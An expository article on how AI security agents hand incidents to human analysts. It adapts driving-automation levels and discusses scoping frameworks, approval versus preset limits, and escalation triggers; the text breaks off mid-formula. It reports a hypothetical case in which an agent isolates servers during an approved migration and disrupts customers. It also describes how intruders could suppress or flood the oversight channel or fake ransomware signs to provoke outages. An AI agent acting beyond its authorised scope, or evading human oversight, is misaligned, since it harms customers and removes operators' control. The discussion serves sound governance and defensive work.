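# Requests to intervene in automated security operations: when a system hands an incident to a human analyst, and whether the analyst can take it

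## What a request to intervene is and where the idea comes from

A request to intervene is a notice from an automated system that a person should begin or resume a task. The term comes from driving automation. A car that drives itself on motorways issues a request to intervene when it meets conditions it cannot handle, and the person in the driver's seat has to take the wheel. The same idea is now used in defending computer networks. Many organisations run software, much of it based on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), that investigates signs of an attack and sometimes acts to stop it. When the software cannot handle a case, it passes the case to a human analyst.

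A request to intervene works only if an analyst is free to answer, is still able to do the task, and can understand the case before the attack has done its damage.

### One alert, from detection to containment

The analyst usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and respond to them. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing automated cyber defence, describes a hypothetical but reasonably realistic example of the work.

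Something starts renaming files in bulk on a server that runs a critical application. Ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, produces a similar pattern. A detection tool matches the activity to that pattern and raises an alert, a notice that something looks suspicious. Most alerts turn out to have harmless causes.

The next step is triage, the first check of the alert. In a SOC without much automation, an analyst does this by hand. The analyst checks which program is renaming the files, which account started it, whether the account has done this before, and whether the IT department planned any work on the server that night. The answers tend to be in different tools, and collecting them takes most of the time. If the analyst finds a record of an approved job, the alert was a false positive (benign activity that a tool or person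 has judged to be an attack), and the analyst closes it. If not, the analyst escalates it (passes it to someone more senior).

The analyst may decide on containment, an action that limits an attack. For a server, this can mean disconnecting it from the network, logging out all its users, or freezing the account its software runs under.

Kang and colleagues describe a scenario in which an automated agent spots the renaming and takes all three containment steps without involving an analyst. The renaming was an approved file migration, and the quarantine disrupts a service that customers were using. Kang and colleagues partly blame the organisation, which had not given the agent its schedule of planned changes. Someone at the organisation knew about the migration, but the agent could have found out only by asking.

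Asking an analyst takes time. If the renaming had been real ransomware, more files would have been lost with every minute the agent waited. Closing the alert in that case would have been the opposite error, a false negative, in which a tool or person judges an attack to be benign.

### The driving standard

The vocabulary for handovers of this kind comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, first issued J3016 in 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 sorts driving systems into levels but imposes no requirements on them.

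It starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, and planning manoeuvres. The task does not include choosing a destination.

SAE treats fallback as a separate function from driving because a system that can drive may be unable to perform the fallback. Fallback is the response when the system can no longer do the driving task, either because something has broken or because the car is leaving the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, such as motorways in fair weather with clear lane markings. A person can perform the fallback by driving on or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A system performs the fallback by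 reaching that condition.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
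| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3, the system drives and a person stands by. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user, someone who is qualified and able to drive and is receptive to requests from the system. SAE compares being receptive to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without monitoring it. The user therefore does not have to supervise the driving, but must be in a state to notice a request and act on it.

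In J3016, a request to intervene is an alert from a Level 3 system telling the fallback-ready user to promptly perform the fallback. In one example, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene and issues a request, and the user takes over and steers around the obstruction. The car still works, so the user does not need to bring it to a minimal risk condition.

At Level 3, the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request to intervene. In another of SAE's examples, a car with a failed radar sensor slows down during that interval so that the user can take over in an orderly way. J3016 sets no exact time limit, which is a matter for driving regulations. Some failures come with no request. When a tyre bursts, for example, the user feels the car pull to one side and has to react.

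The user is responsible for the fallback, so J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for what the vehicle does if the user never responds. After a prolonged lack of response, the vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop wherever it is, for example in its own lane with the hazard lamps on. SAE distinguishes this from a minimal risk condition and treats it as a function of the vehicle, not of the driving system. Level 3 vehicles may have such a strategy but do not need one to meet the definition. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is better than a moving car with no driver, but it is still not very safe.

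A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help whenever the situation calls for one, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lamps and calling for help. A Level 4 motorway feature can still alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end, but if that person is asleep, the car performs the fallback anyway. SAE does not count this alert as a request to intervene, because safe operation does not depend on the person's response. A car that can pull over by itself only where there is a free shoulder remains at Level 3, however rarely its user has to take over.

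The levels record what the designers intended. The manufacturer assigns them, and according to SAE International no practical set of tests could establish a system's level conclusively. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, because the design assigns that role whether or not the person can perform it. The expectation that a person will take over can therefore weaken in two ways. Designers can remove it by building a system that makes the situation safe without human help, or people can stop being ready while the design still requires them to be. The level assignment won't show the second change.

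In September 2026, SAE International revised its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* and replaced the short level names with plainer descriptions. Level 3 now means that the car drives itself within set limits and a person has to drive "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". These descriptions explain the difference between the two levels better than the old names, "conditional" and "high".

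The phrase "request to intervene" appears in neither the new descriptions nor the accompanying scope statement. This is weak evidence that SAE has dropped the term, because SAE's 2021 scope statement also omitted it while the definitions included it, and SAE warns that the new descriptions are not the definitions. ISO's own version of the taxonomy is a second source for the term. SAE described that version in 2021 as technically equivalent to J3016, and it is among the related standards for ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), a standard for Level 3 motorway systems.

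### From the car to the SOC

SentinelOne's undated blog post *The Impact of AI in Accelerating Autonomous Security Operations* brought this vocabulary into security. The post is a proposal rather than a standard, and it comes from a company that sells security software, including an AI analyst advertised at the foot of the post.

The security terms closely follow the driving ones. The dynamic driving task becomes a "Dynamic Security Task", which covers the operational and tactical side of a complete investigation or incident response. The ODD becomes the environment in which the software should carry out such a task. A request to intervene is "a notification by an automated security system to a human analyst" that the analyst should begin or resume the task. SentinelOne also has its own Levels 0 to 5, one of several such scales for security. At Level 3, the software handles certain kinds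 of threat from start to finish and escalates anything complex, anomalous or novel. At Level 4, it manages an entire incident, including recovery, and analysts can take manual control but normally do not.

SentinelOne's main claim about these levels is that "the expectation that the human will take over decreases" as a SOC moves up them. In J3016, that expectation ends only between Level 3 and Level 4, because the system gains the ability to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. SentinelOne's list of terms includes neither fallback nor minimal risk condition. SentinelOne mentions recovery without human intervention at Level 4, but it does not specify what state the software must leave a network in when it cannot finish the job and no analyst answers.

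That gap is hard to fill by analogy with cars. A car can nearly always stop, and stopping usually makes things safer, but cutting off a server may itself cause harm, as it did in the migration case.

It also allows the expectation to fall for the wrong reason. SentinelOne predicts that SOCs will no longer need analysts for day-to-day operations. It also warns that newer analysts who have never mastered the fundamentals may be unable to take over in a crisis, and compares them to drivers who learn only in self-driving cars and never acquire the reflexes. The warning seems right, and it counts against the prediction, because analysts have usually learned the fundamentals through day-to-day operations. SentinelOne says people should keep learning to do the tasks themselves, but does not explain where they would get the practice.

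Security did not adopt J3016's useful distinction between taking over and "remote assistance", in which a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving. In one example, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. Much of what a security agent needs from people is similar. In the file-renaming case, a yes or no from whoever ran the migration would have settled the matter without an analyst having to take over an investigation. SentinelOne's definition covers only the takeover and has no term for the quick question, although the two make very different demands on the person responding.

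Kang and colleagues also build on the governance of autonomous vehicles, but they name three limits to the comparison. One is that the harm from a wrong action can spread. A crash happens in one place, whereas many customers may share a cloud service run by several providers, and an agent that revokes the wrong credentials can lock out people who have never heard of the SOC. Responsibility is also divided. Nobody in a SOC corresponds neatly to the driver, because the organisation that deploys the agent authorises it, while a SOC supervisor oversees it in operation.

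The agent also depends on a long supply chain of software and services, in which suppliers have suppliers of their own. A single command may result from a model, a prompt, a policy, a plug-in and a playbook (a prepared sequence of response steps), each with its own version history. Kang and colleagues therefore want a record that links every command to the exact versions behind it. An analyst who steps in for such an agent takes over a situation that no single supplier could fully explain.

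The third and most serious limit of the analogy is that security operations face an adversary. An attacker inside a network can go after the logs and safeguards through which people oversee the agent, as well as the servers it protects. The other two limits are partly matters of degree, since cars also have supply chains and a faulty update can reach a whole fleet. But the designers of a Level 3 car can usually assume that nobody is trying to keep the alert from reaching the driver. An intruder has good reason to try, either by disabling the channel or by burying the request under false alarms. A driver can also feel the steering wheel pull when a tyre bursts. An analyst has few such direct signals, because most of what an analyst knows about the network comes through tools that the intruder may have reached first.

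### How much AI investigates in late 2026

Most figures on adoption come from companies that sell AI to SOCs, and they vary with the question asked. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported on a survey by one such vendor, Dropzone AI, in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners in North America for another vendor, Crogl, and CIO Dive reported that 62% of organisations had some form of AI.

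The highest number comes from a survey of 250 security professionals for a third vendor, Prophet Security. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reported that 96% were using or evaluating AI. Security Arsenal's *AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) broke this down into 40% who used AI every day and 56% who were still testing it. Two vendors have thus separately reported regular use at about four in ten. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both have a product to sell, and their samples may not resemble SOCs in general.

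The workload explains the appeal. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. Multiplying the two medians gives a crude estimate of 75 hours of work a day, enough to fill the full shifts of more than nine analysts. About a third of the SOCs surveyed had fewer than ten full-time analysts.

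Many alerts therefore go unexamined. Prophet put the share at 28%, Dropzone at 55%, and Crogl's figures imply 63%. These estimates differ too much for any of them to be treated as a reliable measurement, and each company benefits from a large number. But even the lowest is more than a quarter of alerts, and 60% of Prophet's respondents said that an unexamined alert had later become a material incident. An agent that hands its hard cases to people is therefore adding work to a team that already has more alerts than it can examine.

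Satisfaction lags behind adoption. Among Prophet's respondents who already ran AI, 72% reported cutting investigation time by at least a quarter, yet 46% of the teams that had built their own tools had scrapped or replaced them. The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report drew on a survey of roughly 200 SOCs from early in the year; by the account of Cybersensus, 10% of respondents said AI had brought excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% reported some value or none. (It would help to know how that last group divides, since "some" and "none" are different answers.)

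Nearly all of this concerns investigation. Letting software read logs and reach a verdict is a much smaller step than letting it cut off a server unsupervised, and Kang and colleagues judged in 2026 that fully unattended cyber defence was not yet ordinary practice.

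## Deciding what the system may expect of a person

An automated system that passes on its hard cases depends on someone to take them. The organisation that runs it has to decide whether an analyst is on duty at night, how quickly the analyst must answer, and which actions wait for the answer. Organisations tend to relax these requirements as their software improves, which is sometimes justified but sometimes has avoided harm only by luck.

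The expectation that a person will take over can weaken by design, because the system can now make the situation safe alone, or by habit, because requests have become so rare or trivial that people stop preparing for them. One can tell which has happened by considering what would follow if nobody answered a request at three in the morning. The organisation can do without analysts on call at night if the network would still end up in an acceptable state, but not if the attack would continue, however rare requests have become.

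The number of takeovers doesn't measure how much an agent depends on a person. An agent that escalates one case a month may depend on a person for that case as much as one that escalates ten a day, and the analyst who gets the monthly case is probably out of practice.

### Level 3 abilities with Level 4 staffing

Suppose a company installs an agent that handles phishing and common malware from start to finish and passes anything unfamiliar to an analyst. Under J3016, the taxonomy of driving automation, this would be a Level 3 design, in which someone must be available but need not be watching. For three months the agent passes on two cases a week, nearly all harmless. The company then ends its night shift and gives a manager an on-call phone. It is now staffed as if the agent were a Level 4 system, which can reach a safe state alone, but the agent is still Level 3. Nobody notices the gap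 until an intruder does something unfamiliar at night and the agent sends a request and waits for an answer.

The designer who assigns a level of automation has little control over what people then do. This is a bigger problem in security than in driving, because the user of a Level 3 car is at least in the car. In security, the customer decides when analysts are on duty, perhaps based only on the vendor's description of the product as "autonomous" in a brochure.

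Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues in *Cybersecurity AI* that because vendors sell automated tools as autonomous, organisations cut oversight when they need it most. The main example is XBOW, software that attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Its maker called it fully autonomous and said it needed no human input. Yet the company's own security team reviewed about 1,060 findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of flaws.

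The XBOW example doesn't show that the software needed human review, because XBOW's team said it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches also helps to develop a competing tool, so may not be impartial. Some of the judgements about ability are now out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities under a strict ban on human help. The warning about labels still holds, because it concerns what buyers infer from a word. It probably matters more for defence than for testing, because an attacker may take over the network while a defensive agent waits for a person, whereas a testing tool would only lose time.

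Some vendors supply the analysts along with the software. Huntress, which sells round-the-clock monitoring to smaller organisations, uses an investigating agent called Athena. A Huntress product marketing director told SiliconANGLE (2026) that if the agent is not confident in its findings, the case goes straight to one of the company's own human experts. This design still needs people, but the company that built the agent also employs them, so it can hardly overlook that need.

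### What each scheme asks of the person

To know what a "Level 3" product requires, a buyer has to ask which scale the level comes from. SentinelOne's driving-based scale dates back to at least September 2024, when it appeared in a set of slides (SentinelOne, 2024). *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) has five levels, also modelled on J3016. Ghanem's five levels come from older research on how people work with automation and apply to single actions.

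| Level | SentinelOne: the person ... | Mohsin and colleagues: the person ... | Ghanem: the person ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | does all investigation and response | handles every alert and response by hand | performs the action, perhaps with information from the machine |
| 1 | stays active throughout, watches automated tasks and handles their failures | reviews the AI's rankings and suggestions, and decides | weighs the machine's proposal, decides and acts |
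| 2 | oversees the process and often makes the final decision | approves critical actions before they run | approves each action before it runs |
| 3 | takes over when the system meets something it cannot handle | reviews the work periodically and steps in when the AI flags doubt or novelty | sets limits in advance, can stop the machine in real time, and audits a sample afterwards |
| 4 | can take manual control but normally does not | audits decisions and sets policy | learns of the action afterwards, or not at all |
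| 5 | has no part in operations | (no such level) | (no such level) |

The schemes agree quite well up to Level 2 but differ at Level 3. SentinelOne's Level 3 analyst waits for a request, while Ghanem's Level 3 supervisor has a real-time veto. The supervisor must be watching to use it, because the system is not required to request intervention. An organisation that confused Ghanem's Level 3 with Level 3 in J3016, the driving standard, would put someone on call and have nobody in a position to use the veto. Mayoral-Vilches uses another scale, on which Level 4 tools "still require human oversight", although in J3016 safety stops depending on a person at Level 4.

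SentinelOne's own two scales define Level 3 differently. *Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination* sets out a separate five-stage model in which the AI at Level 3 takes only lower-risk actions, such as creating a ticket or making a user log in again, and people decide on wider containment. Level 4 in that model is hypothetical and may depend on AI reaching human-level general intelligence. On the driving-based scale, a Level 3 system handles some threats from beginning to end. SentinelOne could therefore describe the same product as Level 3 on the driving-based scale and beyond Level 3 in the five-stage model.

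Mohsin and colleagues go further than the others and put numbers on the relationship. They define autonomy A, from 0 to 1, as

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust is itself a weighted average of how well the system explains its decisions, how well it has performed and how certain it is. Human involvement H is whatever remains: H = 1 − A.

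Investigating an attack that uses a previously unknown flaw is hard and risky, so C and R might both be 0.9. With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.2, autonomy is 0.28 and human involvement is 0.72, which fits the ranges that Mohsin and colleagues suggest for this kind of work. If trust rises to 0.75 for the same task, autonomy rises to about 0.78, inside their band for Level 3, and human involvement falls to about 0.22. Autonomy reaches 1 when trust is complete, regardless of the risk.

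This makes it hard to tell whether people are less involved because the system was designed to need them less or because they have become used to relying on it. Mohsin and colleagues use "trust" to mean the analyst's confidence in the system, which months of uneventful work will raise even if the system cannot make anything safe alone. Under the formula, that confidence then becomes a reason to involve people less. They do warn against overtrust, and they want trust to match the system's actual reliability. But H measures only how much of the work people do. A Level 3 design may leave an analyst one task a month and still fail without that analyst, so a low H cannot by itself justify removing anyone.

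### Setting autonomy for each action

Applying a single level from any of these scales to a whole SOC is usually a mistake. One agent may read logs, close alerts, isolate laptops and revoke passwords, and a single level for all four will be too strict for reading logs or too loose for revoking passwords.

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system is able to do from what it is permitted to do. An agent that starts choosing its own diagnostic queries becomes more capable but gains no further permission to make changes. They audited 22 systems built on language models for running online services and classified each by what it did in its evaluation. Fourteen only advised people, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes. Those two worked within narrow limits, and neither came with a controlled measurement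 of results in live use. These were research systems for IT operations, and commercial security products may well have gone further. Still, the adoption surveys of SOCs show the same gap between investigating and acting.

How much permission an action should carry depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it in time. Isolating the wrong laptop interrupts one employee's work for an hour or so. Locking the wrong accounts can stop a business, and restoring them doesn't recover the lost day of work. Ghanem treats reversibility as more important than the amount of harm, because an error that someone can undo causes only a limited loss.

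But calling an action reversible tends to hide the fact that reversing it often depends on a person. A block on a suspicious internet address can be set to expire after an hour, so nobody has to lift it. An account disabled by mistake stays disabled until someone with the authority to restore it notices the error. An agent that disables accounts therefore still needs a person to review its work afterwards, and without that review its mistakes are permanent in practice.

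Ghanem adds three further criteria. Time-criticality concerns whether the decision has to come before a competent person could review it. Verifiability is whether some independent check exists, preferably a deterministic one such as a test suite, and not another model that shares the first model's blind spots. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can shape what the machine sees. Together they set a maximum level for each action:

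- Sorting alerts and removing duplicates can run at Level 4, because nothing in the network changes.
- Blocking an address with automatic expiry can run at Level 3.
- Isolating a production machine, meaning one that does live work for the business, can run at Level 3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise it needs approval, at Level 2.
- Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system stays at Level 1 if an attacker may have influenced the machine's idea of normal.
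- Retraining a detection model, switching off a safeguard or changing the agent's own limits remains a decision for people.

The isolation rule is the most useful of these. The same action on the same machine moves up a level because someone has built and tested a way to undo it, regardless of how many quiet months have passed. This is the clearest example of a design change lowering what the system may expect of a person.

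Ghanem lets each organisation set its own thresholds for "low" and "high". This makes the rules easy to adopt but hard to compare, since two SOCs could apply them faithfully and permit quite different actions. The condition for Level 3 also accepts an urgent action that is either reversible or verifiable, so an irreversible action could qualify if a good check existed. Elsewhere, though, Ghanem treats reversibility as the defining property of any action a machine may take at speed. Requiring reversibility seems safer, because a check can confirm that a file is malicious without showing that the business can survive losing the server it sits on.

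### A written scope for the agent

Kang and colleagues offer a more formal way to write such permissions down. Their security version of the operational design domain (ODD) has four dimensions: classes of asset (𝒜), time windows (𝒯), levels of data sensitivity (𝒟) and permitted responses (𝒫). The scope is a set of combinations:

ODD ⊆ 𝒜 × 𝒯 × 𝒟 × 𝒫

The multiplication signs mean every possible way of picking one value from each list, and the subset sign means that the organisation authorises some of these combinations and not others. An action is in scope only if its whole combination is. Kang and colleagues work through an example for a company's SOC:

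| Dimension | Agent may act alone | Agent may not act alone | What happens outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines; sandboxed identities | Production access roles; customer-facing services | Two people must approve |
| Time | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes | The agent only proposes if information about changes is missing or out of date |
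| Data | Public, internal, or rated low under a Korean certification scheme | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | The agent needs explicit authorisation beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policy across several customers | A forbidden action costs the deployment its standing as a careful one |

Isolating an infected laptop can fall inside the scope. On an ordinary afternoon, with an analyst on shift, the agent finds malware on a test laptop that holds internal documents and proposes to cut it off from the network. The asset is non-production, the period is supervised normal operation, the data is internal, and isolating one machine is on the list of responses. All four values are within the scope, so the agent isolates the laptop without asking.

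If the same malware appears at the same hour on a server that runs a customer-facing service, and this server also holds only internal data, three of the four values are unchanged. But the asset isn't on the list, and one failed condition is enough to require the agent to stop and get two people to approve. The agent's skill and its confidence in the diagnosis don't affect the outcome.

The authorised lists in the example give 48 combinations (two kinds of asset, two windows, three data levels and four responses). Some are meaningless, such as isolating an identity as though it were a machine. Because the scope is a subset of these combinations, an organisation can exclude those. It can also be more selective than the example, for instance by letting the system isolate laptops but only slow traffic for test servers.

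Kang and colleagues also intend the scope to widen temporarily, under a condition, Φ, that takes account of circumstances such as the severity of the incident. In their example, strong signs of ransomware, together with a recent check that the software involved is trustworthy, may allow the agent to isolate production machines for a time. (As they define it, Φ applies to combinations already in the scope and so could not add any, but the example makes the intention clear enough.) The exception is sensible because delay does the most harm when ransomware is on a production server. But an intruder who would be content with an outage could imitate the signs of ransomware to get the agent to cause one.

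Besides having a scope, the agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, s₀, it proposes and a person decides. In s₁, it may act alone if it can undo the action within a set time, as with a quarantine it can lift in minutes. In the high-impact state, s₂, it may take drastic steps, such as freezing the account that a critical program runs under, but these require prior authorisation and a compulsory review afterwards. In s₃, the agent halts and keeps only minimal authority. Halting secures the agent but not the network, so s₃ is not by itself a minimal risk condition as J3016 defines it.

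Three tiers attach obligations to these states. An organisation whose agent only advises is in tier T1 and follows ordinary AI governance. In T2, which covers reversible automation, it must also carry out a risk assessment and provide logging, a working override, rollback and safety updates. T3, which covers high-impact automation, adds formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and reports to a registry. Kang and colleagues call the tier an "obligation trigger, not a maturity label". This improves on the numbered maturity scales, which make a higher number look like progress, because a higher tier here mostly means more duties. They would also bar vendors of T1 products from advertising "full autonomy", which is roughly what Mayoral-Vilches wanted.

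An agent that normally works in s₁ drops to s₀ when its information about planned changes goes stale, and from then on every containment step needs a person. A broken calendar feed can therefore give analysts more to do within seconds. A SOC that staffs for its agent's usual state will then be short of people, so the rota has to allow for the state that requires the most work from analysts.

Kang and colleagues have not tested the framework in a working SOC. They apply it to two invented failures to see whether it sorts them sensibly. This evidence supports treating the framework as a good format for recording decisions, but nothing more.

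### Approval or preset limits

Under approval, a person agrees to each action before it happens. Under supervision, the system acts within limits that a person set earlier, and a person can stop it. If nobody is paying attention, a system that needs approval takes no action and the attack may continue, whereas a supervised system goes ahead even when the action is a mistake.

The case for requiring approval starts with the need to prove later that a person authorised an action. Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that securing agents requires verifiable human authorisation. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT, describes an emerging practice in which an agent must stop before a high-risk operation and obtain a cryptographic signature from a person. The signature gives auditors a record of human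 involvement that they can check. ISG, a research and advisory firm, argues on more practical grounds that an AI can recommend a fix without understanding what else depends on the system it is fixing, so organisations should treat the fix like any other operational change, with testing, approval and a rollback plan.

IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat USA conference similarly asked for human oversight of high-risk actions. Oltsik, an industry analyst, told SiliconANGLE at the same event that people are still necessary to make decisions "and will be", but that organisations must think harder about where in the process people belong.

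Opponents of per-action approval mostly object to the number of approvals it requires. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points to organisations that will soon run thousands of agents. Another objection is delay. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the consultancy Dariel interviewed in Gibson's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), points out that automating an investigation saves little time if one person then has to sign off the response. Slankamenac would let agents take limited, reversible steps immediately and accept that perhaps one or two per cent will be wrong. At a thousand actions a month, that is ten to twenty mistakes for someone to reverse by hand. Many organisations could tolerate that number of wrongly isolated laptops, but hardly any could tolerate as many deleted databases.

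Another objection is that the approver may not be much of a safeguard. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues that people defer to a machine's suggestions even when their job is to question them, and so should audit the limits on the machine rather than its individual transactions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) provides some rough data from a browser game that Wauters published, in which players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player let through about a third of the harmful commands, and 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, though many did so partly by blocking a lot of harmless commands.

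Those figures are hard to apply to a SOC. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, a far higher share than people meet at work, and the players knew they were being tested. Both facts should have kept them more alert than a tired analyst. But they were also hurried volunteers with nothing at stake, and a trained analyst with the evidence at hand might do much better. The game does show that requiring a person to click does not guarantee a competent decision.

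Ghanem states the argument for limits most clearly, claiming that at high volume, checking a sample of the actions an agent takes within good limits will catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one. This reads as established fact in one passage, but the article later lists it as a hypothesis that would be refuted if approvers kept up their catch rate as volume rose. Nobody has yet run that experiment on security actions, so the claim is still a hypothesis. It is plausible, but Ghanem acknowledges that sampling would also deprive analysts of routine practice, which the organisation would then have to schedule.

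Supervision depends on somebody being able to stop the system. In an early preview of a 2026 poll, ISACA found that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected to need longer. An agent that can isolate a machine in seconds can take many actions in an hour. If an organisation replaces approval with supervision but has never tested stopping the system, it has given up one safeguard without gaining another.

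Both camps want human approval for high-risk actions. ISACA and the speakers at Black Hat ask for it, and Slankamenac, who objects to approving every step, would also require it for serious actions and prohibit some others altogether. Hardly anyone argues that a system should need approval to read a log file. Approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo, since an analyst who sees three requests a day can study each one. For frequent, reversible actions, preset limits seem better, provided that someone reviews the results and has practised stopping the system. People remain responsible in both arrangements, but under preset limits they exercise much of their judgement before an attack.

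Ghanem disagrees with Kang and colleagues about actions that are both urgent and hard to undo, such as freezing a critical account while an intruder is using it. Ghanem requires the system to wait for approval before taking any action outside the preset limits, and rules the action out if it cannot wait. Kang and colleagues allow some of these actions in the high-impact state if they were authorised in advance. They give freezing a program's account as an example of an automated action, but they also require two approvals for high-impact actions that affect identities. Ghanem's rule will sometimes let through an attack that an immediate, drastic step would have stopped, while pre-authorisation will sometimes shut down a healthy service without anyone agreeing to it at the time. Which error is worse depends on the organisation. A hospital may fear the shutdown more, and a company guarding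 trade secrets may fear the intruder more. Slankamenac assigns the choice to an organisation's leaders, who know which processes must not be interrupted, and leaves security specialists to configure the controls that enforce it.

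## Deciding when the system should ask for help

A written scope defines which actions an automated agent may take without asking, but not when the agent should treat its own verdict as uncertain. Most verdicts lead to no action, because the agent decides that an alert is harmless and closes it. An agent can therefore stay within its scope and still close an alert that an analyst needed to see.

### Six reasons to ask

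Six conditions can trigger a request.

| Trigger | How software can detect it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the authorised scope | Compare the proposed action with the written list | A machine that someone put in the wrong asset class |
| High-impact action | Look up a label fixed in advance for each action | Small actions that do harm when the agent repeats them a thousand times |
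| System fault | Watch for error codes, timeouts and failed updates | A tool that still answers, but with incomplete data |
| Conflicting or missing evidence | List the records a verdict requires and check which ones arrived | Evidence that nobody thought to put on the list |
| Low confidence | Compare the model's estimated chance of being right with a threshold | A model that is confident and wrong |
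| Unfamiliar activity | Measure how far the activity lies from past data | An attack that resembles normal work |

Ordinary code can check scope, impact and faults without using the language model, so triggers based on them are the most dependable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by what the tool does and what a rollback requires in practice, regardless of who authorised the action. An organisation can therefore label each of the agent's tools for reversibility in advance.

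A fault that stops the agent may also stop it from sending a request for help, so a separate program has to detect when the agent stops sending messages.

Missing evidence is harder to detect, because the software needs a list of what should have been there. Kang and colleagues propose measuring the share of required records that are available when an incident happens, with 95% as the default pass mark. They intend this for audits, but an agent could run the same count during an investigation and ask an analyst for help if a required record doesn't load.

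The required records should include the calendar of planned changes, as the file-migration case showed. Such cases are common. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that SOC practitioners attribute most false positives to "benign triggers", in which a tool correctly spots a suspicious pattern that has a legitimate explanation within the organisation.

A trigger does not have to alert an analyst immediately. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a graded scheme: one breach of a threshold narrows what the system may do, repeated breaches switch it to a more conservative policy, and only a sustained high-risk state requires a person's authorisation. This spares analysts from handling many brief glitches, but an intruder may have finished before the high-risk state counts as sustained.

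### Novel incidents and complex incidents

Software has to detect novel and complex incidents in different ways, although descriptions of escalation often group them together, as SentinelOne's does for its Level 3. An incident is novel if it is unlike any the system has processed. It may still be simple, such as an unknown program on one laptop, which the employee who installed it could easily explain. A complex incident can consist entirely of familiar steps spread over several machines or days.

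*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes a complex incident at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility in Illinois. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded files to the server, then used it to scan other networks and guess passwords. Monitoring tools raised 1,069 alerts for just one batch of login attempts. Scanning and password guessing are among the most familiar things a SOC sees, so an agent that judged each alert separately could have closed them all as routine. The agent would have had to connect the alerts with the download to see that an intruder controlled the server.

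The system can detect novelty in a single event by measuring how far the event is from past data. It can detect complexity only after linking events together, for example when the number of machines in one case grows or when a series of searches fails to answer the question. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 works, similarly observes that each alert in a multi-stage attack may be unremarkable by itself.

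Novel and complex cases also need different kinds of help from analysts. One fact may settle a novel case, but a complex case usually needs a full handover. According to Yang and colleagues, 65% of the 227 successful attacks NCSA recorded over two decades took more than one analyst to investigate, and the work after an attack lasted 53 days on average. An agent that spends hours trying to finish such a case alone leaves the analysts with a bigger case and less time.

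### What a request is worth

How much doubt should trigger a request depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an alert belongs to an attack, C_miss the cost of missing that attack, C_review the cost of a review, and d the chance that the reviewing analyst recognises the attack. If the system closes the alert, the expected loss is

p × C_miss

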